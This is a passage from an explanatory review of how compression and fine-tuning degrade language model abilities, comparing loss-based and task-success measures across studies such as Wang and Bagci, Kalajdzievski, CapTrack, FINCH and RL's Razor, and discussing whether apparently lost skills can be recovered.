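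They describe the results with the formula

$$c = e^{-n h}$$

where $c$ is the share of the original score that remains after chance correction. The strength of the damage, $h$, is the same for every task. The fragility, $n$, belongs to one task in one format. If a task with $n = 1$ keeps 80% of its score, a task with $n = 2$ keeps $0.8^2$, or 64%, and a task with $n = 4$ keeps 41%. Stronger damage lowers all three scores but can't change their order.

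The formula accounted for 70 to 95% of the variance in the logarithms of the scores, depending on the model and the damage. Because $h$ can take any value at each level of damage, the formula allows a plateau that all tasks share, but it doesn't allow one task to stay at its original score while another collapses. But the fit is a weak test of this restriction because Wang and Bagci used only scores between 3% and 97% of the original.

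To compare two kinds of damage, they separated the task's effect on fragility from the format's effect, then correlated the task effects. Within a model, two kinds of random damage had a median correlation of 0.90. Compression and random damage had a median correlation of 0.875, even though compression methods use calibration text to choose what to remove and could easily have damaged tasks in a different order. Without the three most robust tasks and the most fragile one, the second correlation drops to 0.73, which is still far higher than chance would produce.

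The order was also similar across models. Correlations between models had medians of 0.83 to 0.91 under random damage, 0.92 under Wanda and 0.93 under SparseGPT. The exception was GPTQ, whose median was only 0.095, although Wang and Bagci had predicted at least 0.6. Within a single model, GPTQ followed the order of random damage fairly well, with correlations from 0.53 to 0.90. Sparse data may partly explain the low median between models, since the comparison covers only six pairs of models and Wang and Bagci tested at most four GPTQ settings per model, compared with eight levels of pruning.

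Wang and Bagci's shared order does not necessarily contradict Cheng and colleagues, who found none, because the two studies measure different things. Cheng and colleagues compare rises in loss on reference solutions, and a rise of one nat need not reduce every skill's correct answers by the same share. Their question-answering loss often fell when no better answers would be expected. Two of their three skills also involve long solutions, for which Wang and Bagci's order was unreliable. The evidence for a fixed order therefore covers only success on short answers, under random damage and pruning.

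### Secure answers and familiar answers

Margins help predict which tasks fail first. Wang and Bagci measured each task's average margin between whole answers in the undamaged models. Tasks with smaller margins tended to fail earlier in every model, with rank correlations of 0.58 to 0.73. Original accuracy was a weaker predictor in six of the seven models, so the order of failure doesn't just reflect how hard the tasks are.

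They also derive how fragility should depend on the margin. As in the earlier calculation for noisy weights, an answer's survival depends only on the ratio of its margin to $\sigma$, the typical size of the random shifts. For a task with a typical margin $\mu$, the formula $c = e^{-nh}$ requires this dependence to split into a part for the task and a part for the damage. Only a power law does that:

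$$n \propto \mu^{-\beta}, \qquad h \propto \sigma^{\beta}$$

The median estimate of $\beta$ was 1.95. With $\beta = 2$, a task with twice the margin is a quarter as fragile. But the estimates for individual models ranged from 0.74 to 3.07, so the agreement with 2 is loose. The derivation also assumes the exponential formula without explaining it. If every item had the same margin and the shifts followed a bell curve, the scores would not fit a power law.

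Margins at individual tokens were much less useful. Among tasks in the same format, they had a correlation of −0.03 with fragility, compared with 0.80 for margins between whole answers. Wang and Bagci had wrongly predicted that the gaps at the decisive tokens of a written answer would account for its fragility. The order in which tasks fail therefore can't be predicted by assuming that each token fails when damage exceeds its own margin. Whole-answer margins, however, were poor at predicting which individual facts a compressed model could no longer write down, with correlations of only 0.09 to 0.13.

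For individual facts, how often the answer appears in training text matters more. Because the models' training data is undisclosed, Wang and Bagci counted answers in Dolma, a public collection of about 2.6 trillion tokens. They considered only facts that the undamaged model knew. Capitals that appeared more often together with their country survived more damage, with a median correlation of 0.42. The correlation was 0.38 for answers to science questions. For codes that the model only had to find in the prompt, it was just 0.08, as expected if frequency affects recall in particular.

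The frequency of the answer matters here, not the frequency of the subject. Among countries mentioned equally often, models kept the capital longer if it was mentioned more often, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.70. Among capitals mentioned equally often, the frequency of the country had no consistent effect. This may explain why Wu and colleagues, who grouped questions by the popularity of their subject, found that compression spared obscure knowledge. Damaged models also tended to replace a rare answer with a more common one. When a model named the wrong capital from the test's list, that capital was more frequent than the correct one in 62 to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

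In these results, compression damaged some kinds of knowledge more than others. Capitals of well-known countries were among the most robust tasks in every model, while knowledge questions from MMLU were more fragile than the average task. A benchmark made up mostly of common facts will therefore understate what a model has lost. This matters most when the important answer is a rare one, such as an uncommon diagnosis, though Wang and Bagci did not test medical decisions.

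### Strict formats and apparent loss

The format of the answer affected the scores more than the task did. In the hardest format, writing the answer twice, most outputs that failed to follow the template still contained the right answer, so Wang and Bagci rescored every output and gave credit if the right answer was present, whatever the template. The next table compares the two ways of scoring, with choosing from a list as the reference. The last two columns apply $c = e^{-nh}$ to damage that leaves 90% of the score for choosing.

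| Format | Fragility, strict scoring | Fragility, content only | Score kept, strict | Score kept, content only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose from a list | 1 | 1 | 90% | 90% |
| Write the answer | 1.5 | 1.45 | 85% | 86% |
| Write it in JSON | 2.5 | 1.64 | 77% | 84% |
| Write it twice | 8 | 1.93 | 43% | 82% |

Under strict scoring, a model asked to write its answer twice appears to have lost more than half of its ability at this level of damage, but most of the difference comes from the template. Counting any output that contains the right answer is generous, so the true loss of content may be somewhat larger than the last column shows.

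The same thing happens in practical uses such as function calling, where a model has to write a request that another program can read. Wang and Bagci found that 68% of the errors caused by damage were format failures, and 77% of those had the right function and inputs. These requests still fail in use, so the strict score is the relevant one for deployment. But a stricter output method or a tolerant parser might fix them, while neither would restore a forgotten fact.

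It is still unclear why writing an answer twice is so fragile. JSON is more robust, even though it requires more exact template tokens and should therefore fail first. Wang and Bagci tested four explanations based on the undamaged model's confidence in the required output, and none accounted for the difference.

Writing an answer is also somewhat harder than recognizing it, even without a template. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) tested whether pruned models could write an answer, pick it from a list or produce it in a broader search. The models often still ranked the answer fairly high without putting it first, but smaller Qwen models more often lost the ability to recognize it too. Wang and Bagci's evidence depends on how they correct for guessing. When they assumed that a model can't guess a written answer, picking an answer held up better than writing one in only five of eight models,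 although they had predicted at least seven.

Format doesn't explain every loss in written answers. Ye and colleagues examined 1,131 errors that copies of Llama compressed with GPTQ or SparseGPT made on numerical questions the original had answered correctly. Only 32 were format errors. Two thirds were mistakes in reasoning or arithmetic, and most of the rest involved units or reading the wrong figure from the source report. Their judge accepted equivalent forms of the same number, which probably kept the number of format errors low.

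### Published rankings

Studies of compression often conclude that one skill is more fragile than another, but they contradict each other. Many compare a written task with a multiple-choice task, which varies both skill and format. Wang and Bagci reviewed 20 studies of damaged models and could recompute 13 rankings. In nine of these, the gap between skills shrank, vanished or reversed once they corrected for guessing or compared tasks in the same format.

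One of the reversals concerns errors caused by flipped bits. Huang, Di and Li reported the largest drops on code, at 5.0 points, and on BoolQ's yes/no questions, at 4.2. But a model that scores 70% on yes/no questions is only 20 points above the guessing rate, so a drop of 4.2 points would be 21% of its measurable ability. After correcting for guessing, the loss was 12 to 24% on two-option benchmarks but only 3.6% on written school mathematics.

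The correction doesn't always remove the difference. Shiyao Li and colleagues found that rounding weights to 3 bits hurt school mathematics more than MMLU. After correction, the losses were nearly equal in the 7-billion-weight model, at 42% for mathematics and 38% for MMLU, but in the 13-billion-weight model they were 34% and 17%. When Gromov and colleagues removed a fifth of a model's layers, its score in school mathematics fell from 50.0 to 10.6 while its MMLU score held steady. The MMLU score also held steady when the model had to write out its reasoning first, so the format can't explain that gap.

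Wang and Bagci did these recalculations themselves and had to read some values off published graphs. The results also favour their argument, so an independent check would be useful. Still, the arithmetic of guessing rates is not in dispute, and that alone makes any ranking based on raw points unreliable.

### Forecasting what a compressed model keeps

If every task has a stable fragility, someone could measure it once and use it to forecast the effect of compression. To test this, Wang and Bagci measured fragility under random damage. Then, for each compressed model, they estimated the strength $h$ from four tasks and predicted accuracy on the other twelve.

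| Basis of the forecast | Typical error in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Every task loses the same share | 20.0 to 21.3 |
| Original accuracy of the task | 18.5 to 20.5 |
| Original margins, with format effects from other models | 13.3 to 14.2 |
| Fragility measured in other model families | 11.7 to 12.5 |
| Fragility measured in the same model | 11.0 to 11.8 |

Using fragility cut the forecast error almost in half, and fragility figures from other model families worked nearly as well as the model's own. An engineer could therefore get a rough forecast without first deliberately damaging the model.

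With an error of 11 points, the forecasts missed the 10-point target that Wang and Bagci had set in advance. They point out that two runs of the same random damage at the same strength differ by 11.7 points, so the method may be close to the best possible. But the error is too large for choosing between two good 4-bit copies, whose scores may differ by only a point or two. The forecast is more useful for identifying which skills to test. When compression was mild and models kept at least 85% of their ability, the predicted order of losses still had a rank correlation of 0.55 to 0.65 with the actual order.

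The forecasts don't extend reliably to long answers. Wang and Bagci tested four models on step-by-step mathematics, programming, instruction following and function calling, under random noise and under Wanda pruning. They predicted that at least 75% of the 16 task-model pairs would rank about the same in fragility under both kinds of damage, but only 62.5% did. Step-by-step mathematics was more fragile under pruning than under noise in three of the four models, so a forecast based on noise could badly underestimate how much mathematical reasoning a pruned model has lost.

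## Forgetting after fine-tuning, by loss and by task success

Unlike noise and rounding, fine-tuning is meant to change a model's probabilities. It makes the training answers more probable, which makes other outputs less probable. The loss on older text can therefore rise even if the model has only learned to write differently and can still do everything it could before.

Suppose a reference answer reads "The capital of France is Paris." and fine-tuning trains the model to answer in one word. The original model starts its answer with "The" with probability 0.80. After fine-tuning, this falls to 0.05 because the model is now more likely to start with "Paris". The loss at the first token rises by log 16, or 2.77 nats, which adds 0.40 nats to the average over the seven tokens of the reference. Both models give the right answer under greedy decoding.

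A change in length has a similar effect. If a model has learned to end its replies after one sentence with a probability of 0.95, it can give the next token of a longer reference a probability of at most 0.05, so the loss on that token is at least about 3 nats. Fine-tuning can also make a model more or less confident without changing which tokens it ranks first. Researchers can remove much of that effect by fitting a temperature, but style and length have no equally simple correction. Computing the loss only on the tokens that contain the answer helps somewhat.

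In the GPT-2 experiment described earlier, for example, ordinary fine-tuning raised the loss on web text by 0.55 nats but lowered HellaSwag accuracy by only 0.4 points. Behaviour can also change without a matching change in loss. Whether a chat model refuses a harmful request often depends on the first few words of its reply, so loss measured on encyclopedia articles may not reflect a change in how often it refuses.

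### Comparing a model's answers with the original's

Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, argued that scoring a fine-tuned model against correct answers or real text can hide forgetting. If the original model was bad at a task, it had little to forget. If fine-tuning improves some answers and spoils others, the two effects can cancel out. If the original model gave the true next word a low probability, fine-tuning may hardly change that probability.

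Kalajdzievski therefore used the original model's predictions as the standard. At each position $t$ of a text, let $\hat{y}_t$ be the token that the original model predicts. Forgetting is the fine-tuned model's average loss on those tokens:

$$L_f = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_{\theta_1}(\hat{y}_t \mid y_{<t})$$

Kalajdzievski fine-tuned Llama 2 7B chat on 6,400 examples from OpenOrca, a collection of instructions with answers written by OpenAI's models. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell only from 54.1% to 52.0%, but the fine-tuned model chose the same answer as the original on 67.2% of the questions.

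Kalajdzievski takes this to mean that 32.8% of the model's answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. That is the upper limit, because some answers may have changed from one wrong option to another. If none did, the model went from right to wrong on 17.5% of the questions and from wrong to right on 15.4%. If no answers went from wrong to right, only 2.1% went from right to wrong, and the other changes were all between wrong options. We can't tell from the three percentages where in this range the true figures fall. But in either case, the model's choices changed much more than its accuracy, and far more than they usually do between repeated runs of an unchanged model.

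The measure also has a weakness that KL divergence doesn't share: it improves when the fine-tuned model becomes more confident than the original in the original's first choice. Suppose the original model gives its first choice a probability of 0.6 and its only rival 0.4, and fine-tuning changes these to 0.9 and 0.1. The loss on the original's first choice falls from 0.51 to 0.11 nats, so the fine-tuned model scores better than the original. The KL divergence is 0.31 nats, which correctly indicates a change. Extra confidence in some predictions can therefore offset disagreements elsewhere in the text.

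The main experiments used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. Kalajdzievski trained adapters (the added weights) of six sizes for up to 260 steps, either on OpenOrca or on 100 news articles that appeared after the model's pretraining, and measured forgetting on Wikipedia text. Forgetting rose in a straight line as the loss on the new data, $L_{ft}$, fell:

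$$L_f \approx s - c\,L_{ft}$$

The slope $c$ was 1.73 for OpenOrca and 1.06 for the news articles, so an improvement of 0.1 nats on the new data went with about 0.17 or 0.11 nats of forgetting. The line accounted for 94.5% and 97.4% of the variance. The number of trained weights, $P$, and the number of steps, $N$, mattered mainly because they affected how well the model fitted the new data. A formula with both gave a slightly better fit:

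$$L_f \approx A - B\left[\left(\frac{a}{P}\right)^{\alpha} + \left(\frac{b}{N}\right)^{\beta}\right]^{\rho}$$

The other letters are positive constants fitted to each dataset. Under this formula, forgetting increases with the number of weights trained and the number of training steps, but ever more slowly. Kalajdzievski concluded that neither stopping early nor training fewer weights can avoid forgetting if the model is to reach a given loss on the new data.

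The results for task success are less uniform. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell substantially after training on the news articles but not after training on OpenOrca, although the measure based on the original model's predictions rose in both cases. Refusals of harmful requests fell more after training on OpenOrca. When Kalajdzievski read the replies to 50 such requests, the original model had refused 32, the model trained on news 24, and the model trained on OpenOrca 16. Neither fine-tuned model refused a request that the original had answered. Even the smaller change, eight refusals lost and none gained, is unlikely to be chance, because if losses and gains were equally likely, all eight changes would be losses only once in 256 times.

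The law is therefore good evidence of how far predictions shift under this kind of training, but it doesn't establish how much ability a model must lose. It comes from runs that varied adapter size and the number of steps. Rofin and colleagues later found that models with the same training loss forgot different amounts depending on the learning rate, so loss on the new data doesn't in general determine how much a model forgets.

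### Loss and exact answers on old training data

Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, measured forgetting by both loss and task success. They used models with public training data, such as OLMo, so they could test each model on text it had been trained on. In one experiment, they fine-tuned OLMo-7B separately on 85 tasks and recorded the rise in log-perplexity, which is the same as loss, on each of 141,876 passages. For an instruction-trained OLMo model, they also recorded which questions it had answered correctly before fine-tuning but no longer answered with an exact match afterward.

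They arranged the results in a table with a row for each new task and a column for each old example. The simplest approximation gives each task a strength $\alpha_i$ and each example a fragility $\beta_j$:

$$z_{ij} \approx \alpha_i\,\beta_j$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the forgetting of example $j$ after training on task $i$. The logarithm of Wang and Bagci's formula for compression has the same form, a task's fragility times the strength of the damage. For the OLMo models, one product of this form accounted for more than half of the variance in the rise in loss, and a sum of three accounted for at least 69%. So some old examples were easier to forget whatever the model learned next. But much of the forgetting depended on the particular pair of task and example, as we would expect if fine-tuning moves the weights in a different direction for each task.

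Similarity between the new task and the old example barely predicted forgetting. Every similarity measure Jin and Ren tried had a correlation below 0.1 with the rise in loss. Even the standard estimate from calculus, which multiplies the slope of the loss surface by the change in the weights, had a correlation of −0.003. This may be because the slope is small in a trained model, so curvature matters more. Jin and Ren also compressed the slopes before multiplying, which could have hidden a weak relationship.

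Jin and Ren don't say in the text of their study whether the examples whose loss rose most were also the ones that the model began to get wrong. They chose loss as their main measure partly because earlier research had found that it correlates well with other scores. That research compared models during pretraining, and the correlation may not hold after fine-tuning. Their evidence that loss and exact match identify the same forgotten examples is indirect. Forgetting had a simple structure by both measures, and they could predict both from the forgetting that other tasks had caused. Their best method for predicting lost exact matches reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and completeness) of 58.2, compared with 6.4 for random guessing.

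Jin and Ren then used their predictions to reduce forgetting. While fine-tuning a model, they regularly mixed in a few old examples, favouring those they predicted the model was most likely to forget. In most of their experiments, this protected other old examples significantly better than mixing in random ones, as measured by loss or by the overlap between the model's words and the reference answer. The benefit on standard benchmarks was very small. The table below gives average scores, in percent, for the instruction-trained OLMo model after fine-tuning on four new tasks.

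| Benchmark | Before | No old examples | Random old examples | Targeted old examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 18.20 | 17.21 | 17.37 | 17.43 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 37.65 | 36.76 | 36.85 | 36.89 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 39.93 | 21.04 | 20.97 | 21.14 |
| MUSR (reasoning about stories) | 38.31 | 40.20 | 39.77 | 39.50 |
| GPQA (hard science questions) | 26.35 | 27.99 | 27.73 | 27.69 |

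None of the gains from targeted examples were statistically significant, and the model lost almost half its IFEval score with or without them. The method would be worth recommending based on loss on old training data, but it showed no benefit for following instructions. The two evaluations used different material as well as different measures, so this isn't a pure test of loss against task success. It does show that protecting a model's predictions on old text doesn't necessarily protect the skills its users care about.

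### Knowledge, robustness and habits

In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual benchmarks are too narrow to detect much of what fine-tuning changes. Their test suite sorts 28 benchmarks into three groups. The first covers what a model can do with a good prompt, including knowledge, reasoning and robustness to other languages or rephrased questions. The second covers what it does by default, such as how long its replies are and when it declines to answer. The third covers how reliably it follows instructions and formats and keeps track of a conversation.

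The researchers tested seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with up to 80 billion weights, after training on legal or medical material. They compared two training methods. Instruction fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate example replies, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of a better and a worse reply. Some results for instruction fine-tuning on the legal mixture, as a percentage of the original score, were:

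| Measure | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, mathematics and code | −4.3 | −11.3 | little change |
| Following instructions | −13.5 | −2.9 | −2.1 |
| Share of the expected content in replies | −14.1 | −18.5 | −0.9 |
| Answering when the task is underspecified | −17.5 | −54.9 | little change |
| Length of replies | −35.8 | −39.3 | −3.4 |
| Use of lists, tables and other formatting | −41.3 | −46.5 | −6.9 |

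The largest changes were in habits, though Llama's multilingual score also fell by 29.4%. Ordinary benchmark checks could miss such losses. After fine-tuning on legal data, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model's scores rose by 0.4% on MMLU-Pro and 0.7% on IFEval, but its multilingual score fell by 16.4%.

These figures are better measures of how much a model's behavior changed than of how much capability it lost. A lawyer may prefer shorter replies with fewer bullet points, and declining to answer an underspecified question can be sensible. Thede and colleagues acknowledge that not every change is harmful, but still count these changes as forgetting in their averages. Percentages of the original score are also hard to compare across tests without a correction for guessing like the one Harmon and colleagues used, because guessing raises multiple-choice scores but doesn't affect the length of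 replies.

CapTrack uses task scores and measures of behaviour, not loss. Measuring loss as well could change the interpretation of the fall in the first row of the table, which came mainly from mathematics and code. The fine-tuned models also wrote shorter replies, and Llama used 13.6% fewer reasoning steps on hard problems. They may have made more mistakes because they skipped steps, not because they had forgotten how to do them. Measuring loss on a reference solution with teacher forcing would supply the missing steps. If a model still predicted the numbers in that solution well, much of its mathematical knowledge would probably be intact.

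Loss would be less useful for measuring changes in the habits. The loss on the original model's long replies would surely rise, but researchers couldn't tell from that alone whether the new model left out important content or just unnecessary words. Average loss on English text would probably also miss declines in other languages, so researchers would need a separate text for each language.

DPO caused much less drift than instruction fine-tuning. To check that this wasn't due to the training data, Thede and colleagues repeated the comparison under matched conditions and found an average fall of 2.7% for DPO and 12.7% for instruction fine-tuning. Applying DPO after instruction fine-tuning also reversed some of the forgetting. Llama's fall in instruction following shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%. The skill may have survived instruction fine-tuning, or the model may have learned it again from the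 preference data.

### Models pretrained for longer

The starting model also affects how much capability fine-tuning removes. Springer and colleagues use "catastrophic overtraining" for cases where longer pretraining makes a model worse after fine-tuning. They report such cases both for instruction fine-tuning and for training a language model to handle images. They also analyse a simplified linear model that learns the features of its data one after another. In that model, longer pretraining makes the weights increasingly sensitive to later changes, and performance after fine-tuning eventually gets worse.

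Perplexity showed the effect of overtraining in the small models described earlier, while benchmark scores showed it in OLMo-1B but not in the larger OLMo model. A reader who looked at task success alone would therefore see overtraining as a problem of particular models and amounts of data, not an established rule.

A lower final score can also reflect a lower starting score, in which case the final score alone would exaggerate the damage from fine-tuning. If the longer-pretrained model started with a higher score than the other version and ended with a lower one, it lost more. Reporting both versions' scores before and after fine-tuning shows which of these happened.

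### A proof about loss and a test of accuracy

Prashant and colleagues define forgetting as a rise in loss on old tasks in their theory, but they test their method by benchmark accuracy. At training step $i$, with learning rate $\eta_i$ and a loss of $L_i$ on the current batch of new examples, their bound is

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \leq C_1\,\eta_i\sqrt{L_i} + C_2\,\eta_i^2 L_i$$

A small weight update can change the log-probability of an old answer by at most an amount roughly proportional to the update's length. That length is the learning rate times the slope of the new loss, and the slope is at most a constant times the square root of the loss. The method, FINCH, therefore divides the learning rate by $\sqrt{L_i}$, so that the main term of the bound on the change is the same at every step.

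The proof limits the change in log-probability for every old answer. If no answer's log-probability changes by more than $B$, the gap between two answers changes by at most $2B$, so any answer that led by more than $2B$ stays in first place. This connects the theory to task success, which a bound on average loss alone wouldn't do. But the theorem only establishes that the constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ exist, and Prashant and colleagues don't claim that the bound is tight, so it can't be used to work out how many benchmark answers are safe. The theorem also assumes plain gradient descent, while the experiments used AdamW.

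In one set of experiments, the researchers taught two models facts about invented authors. The next table shows accuracy on the new questions and the change in older scores, in points.

| Model and method | New facts (%) | HellaSwag | WinoGrande | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary | 83.5 | −7.3 | −2.0 | −9.4 | −19.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, small learning rate | 65.8 | −3.8 | −2.2 | +3.1 | −3.2 |
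| Qwen3-4B, FINCH | 83.3 | −0.6 | +1.4 | +0.5 | −0.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, ordinary | 83.3 | −10.4 | −0.3 | −21.7 | −3.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, FINCH | 84.3 | −4.2 | +2.2 | 0.0 | −2.6 |

A small fixed learning rate also reduced forgetting, but the model learned far fewer of the new facts. FINCH avoided most of the damage without this reduction in learning. It therefore seems unlikely that a model must forget a fixed amount to reach a given level on a new task.

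Prashant and colleagues calculate their 93% reduction by adding up gains and losses across all their experiments, which gives a total fall of 3.9 points with FINCH and 61.9 with ordinary training. Gains on one benchmark can hide losses on another in such a sum. FINCH still looks good when gains are left out, but the percentage changes. For Llama in the table, it reduces the average fall by 87% if gains count and by 81% if they don't.

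FINCH's apparent benefit might shrink further if measured by loss. The researchers asked the Qwen model how confident it was in its answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They scored its stated confidence with the Brier score, here the average squared gap between that confidence and whether the answer was right. Ordinary training worsened this score by 14.7 points, and FINCH worsened it by 9.1, only 38% less. On the same questions, ordinary training lowered accuracy by 13.9 points and FINCH lowered it by 2.6.

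The model's confidence changed considerably even though its answers were mostly as good as before. This doesn't prove that loss on the old answers rose, because stated confidence isn't the same as token probability. But if token probabilities shifted in a similar way, a study based on loss would find more remaining damage than one based on accuracy. It would probably still find less damage with FINCH than with ordinary training.

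### Predicting forgetting from the new task

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, connect the two measures more directly by using KL divergence to predict the fall in benchmark scores. They compute it only on prompts from the new task, which is useful because nobody can list and test everything a model could do before fine-tuning.

Researchers trained dozens of copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with different settings, on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools. Some copies learned by supervised fine-tuning and others by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. The researchers then tested the models' earlier abilities on six benchmarks, including MMLU, IFEval and a set of programming problems. Among models that did equally well on the new task, those trained by reinforcement learning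 had forgotten much less. On mathematics, even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp fall in scores on the six benchmarks.

A curve based on KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variance in forgetting among the language models. To test the relationship more carefully, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to recognize both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it to tell even digits from odd ones. KL divergence on the digits accounted for 96% of the variance in what the network forgot about clothing. Total variation accounted for 80%, and several measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for only 34 to 58%. Some networks forgot nothing even though their weights had moved far, while others forgot after a small change, which agrees with the earlier evidence that distance in the weights is a poor guide to forgetting.

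The digit task also helps explain why reinforcement learning forgets less. When the picture shows an even digit, the network is right if it outputs any even digit. Suppose that for a picture of a 4, it assigns a total probability of 0.85 to even digits, including 0.10 to the digit 8. Reinforcement learning can succeed by reducing the probabilities of odd digits to zero and scaling up those of even digits in proportion. The KL of the new distribution from the old one is then $-\log 0.85$, or 0.16 nats. Supervised labels might instead train the network to always answer 8, for which the KL is $-\log 0.10$, or 2.30 nats. Both networks would be right every time, but the second would have changed far more.

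Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning reaches the correct solution with the lowest KL from the original model. The proof uses KL measured on samples from the new model, while their best predictor of forgetting uses samples from the original. The difference seems minor, since the proof's version still accounted for 93% of the variance in forgetting on the digit task. In a further test that supports their explanation, supervised fine-tuning on the correct labels that required the smallest KL caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The choice of training answers therefore matters more than whether the method is supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

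Forgetting in this study means a fall in task scores. The advantage of reinforcement learning might look smaller if forgetting were measured by loss on old text, because such training can change a model's confidence without changing its answers. Measuring loss might also show that some of the damage from supervised fine-tuning was a change of style or answer format. The supervised models would still have scored worse on older benchmarks, but either finding could change the explanation. The choice of benchmarks also matters. Thede and colleagues tried a reinforcement learning method on their medium-sized models and found little forgetting on average, but some models got noticeably worse at following formats and other protocols.

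KL on the new task is useful for comparing training runs, but no single KL value marks the limit of safe change for every task. The remaining 29% of the variance in the language models may be measurement noise, as the researchers suggest, or it may reflect differences that KL leaves out. Felicio found that the same average KL corresponded to very different numbers of changed tokens on different texts. A KL threshold that works for training on mathematics would need to be checked again before being used for training on tool use.

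In a public exchange in late 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers' models be compared by perplexity. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), pointed out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the later reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about equal pretraining losses but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that open reasoning models with the same base-model perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best open models did overall. Base-model loss also can't measure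 what a model forgets during reinforcement learning, so a developer has to test the model after that stage to find out.

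## Testing whether a missing skill can be recovered

Neither loss nor task success is enough on its own to determine whether a fine-tuned model has lost a skill or only stopped showing it, because a change in how the model answers can make the right answer as improbable as lost knowledge can.

### Two models with the same loss and the same score

Suppose an evaluator asks two fine-tuned models for the capital of Australia and accepts only the name of a city. Both models have picked up the habit of replying with an option letter, as if in an exam. Treating each city as a single token, their probabilities for the first token of the reply are:

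| First token | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| the letter B | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Canberra | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Sydney | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Melbourne | 0.005 | 0.06 |
| Perth | 0.005 | 0.05 |

Under greedy decoding, both models write the letter and score zero, and both have a loss of 3.22 nats on "Canberra". But Model A gives Canberra four times the probability of any other city, while Model B gives it the lowest probability of the four cities.

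The evaluator now asks for the name of a city instead of a letter. Suppose this rules out the letter as an answer and raises the cities' probabilities in proportion. Model A gives Canberra a probability of 0.67 and answers correctly. Model B gives it 0.20 and answers "Melbourne", which has 0.30. This would suggest that Model A only had the wrong answer format, while Model B has also lost the ability to rank the cities correctly. One question isn't enough to confirm this, since a model that ordered four cities at random would put the right one first a quarter of the time. The evaluator would have to repeat the test with many countries.

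Model B might still store the fact even though it doesn't appear in the output. Researchers can check with increasingly invasive tests, from changing the prompt to retraining the model. If changing the prompt is enough to restore a skill, the model clearly still had it, but if the skill returns only after retraining, the model may have learned it again. Failure to restore a skill by retraining is stronger evidence that it is gone than failure to restore it with a new prompt.

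### Changing the prompt or the answer format

*Graceful Forgetting in Generative Language Models* (2025) describes a method that deliberately lets a model forget some tasks so that it learns another one better. In the paper's tests, an answer counted only if it followed the phrase "The answer is". When the new task was school mathematics, scores on other tasks could drop a lot, and the models often stopped answering in the multiple-choice format. The paper calls this "superficial forgetting". Damaged models that give the right answer but break a template are a similar case.

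The prompt also made a large difference for Harmon and colleagues' code-trained models, which sometimes put their answers inside programs. These models seemed to have forgotten a great deal when given chat-style prompts, but much less when given worked examples.

Format can also vary by chance. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the random seed. Two runs scored about 76% and the third 68.7%. The third run left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. Its score on logic questions also fell, so format may not explain the whole gap. Someone who had trained only that run could have mistaken the effect of an unlucky seed for forgetting.

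If the skill reappears under a new prompt, the weights still support it and the first score understated it, unless the prompt itself taught the task, as worked examples can. To check for this, the evaluator should give the same prompt to a model that never had the skill. If the skill doesn't reappear, the evaluator has learned only that the prompts tried so far don't recover it.

### Ranking the right answer against its rivals

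Scoring listed answers avoids the format problem, because the model doesn't have to write anything. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define how well a model knows a fact as the share of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher:

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of a right and a wrong answer}}$$

Random scores would give 0.5 on average. In the example, $K$ is 1 for Model A and 0 for Model B.

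Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found the pattern of Model A in a small network that stores facts. They trained it on old facts whose answers came from both halves of a vocabulary, then on new facts whose answers came from only one half. Recall of the old facts with answers in the other half collapsed. It partly recovered as training went on, although the network never saw those facts again, and later declined slowly. At the lowest point, the network still ranked the right answer first among the answers in that half for most of these facts.

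Training on the new facts had shifted the network's internal states in one common direction, which made every answer in the new half more probable. This hid the old facts but mostly preserved the order of the answers within the old half. Once the network had learned the new facts one by one, the common shift began to interfere, and further training reversed it. Changes specific to each old fact kept accumulating and caused the later decline. A transformer trained on invented biographies went through the same phases. Subtracting the average change in the logits of the old facts removed the collapse and left only the slow decline.

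If a model consistently gives the right answer a higher probability than plausible wrong answers, that is good evidence that it still has the fact, unless the right answer scores higher merely because it is a more common word. If the right answer ranks no higher than it would by chance, changing the answer format alone is unlikely to help the model answer correctly. But rewording the question might change the ranking, and the network might contain information that its output probabilities don't reflect.

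### Sampling many answers

Greedy decoding shows only the most probable reply. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, studied unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge, and sampled many replies to each question. If each reply reveals the answer with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ replies does is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

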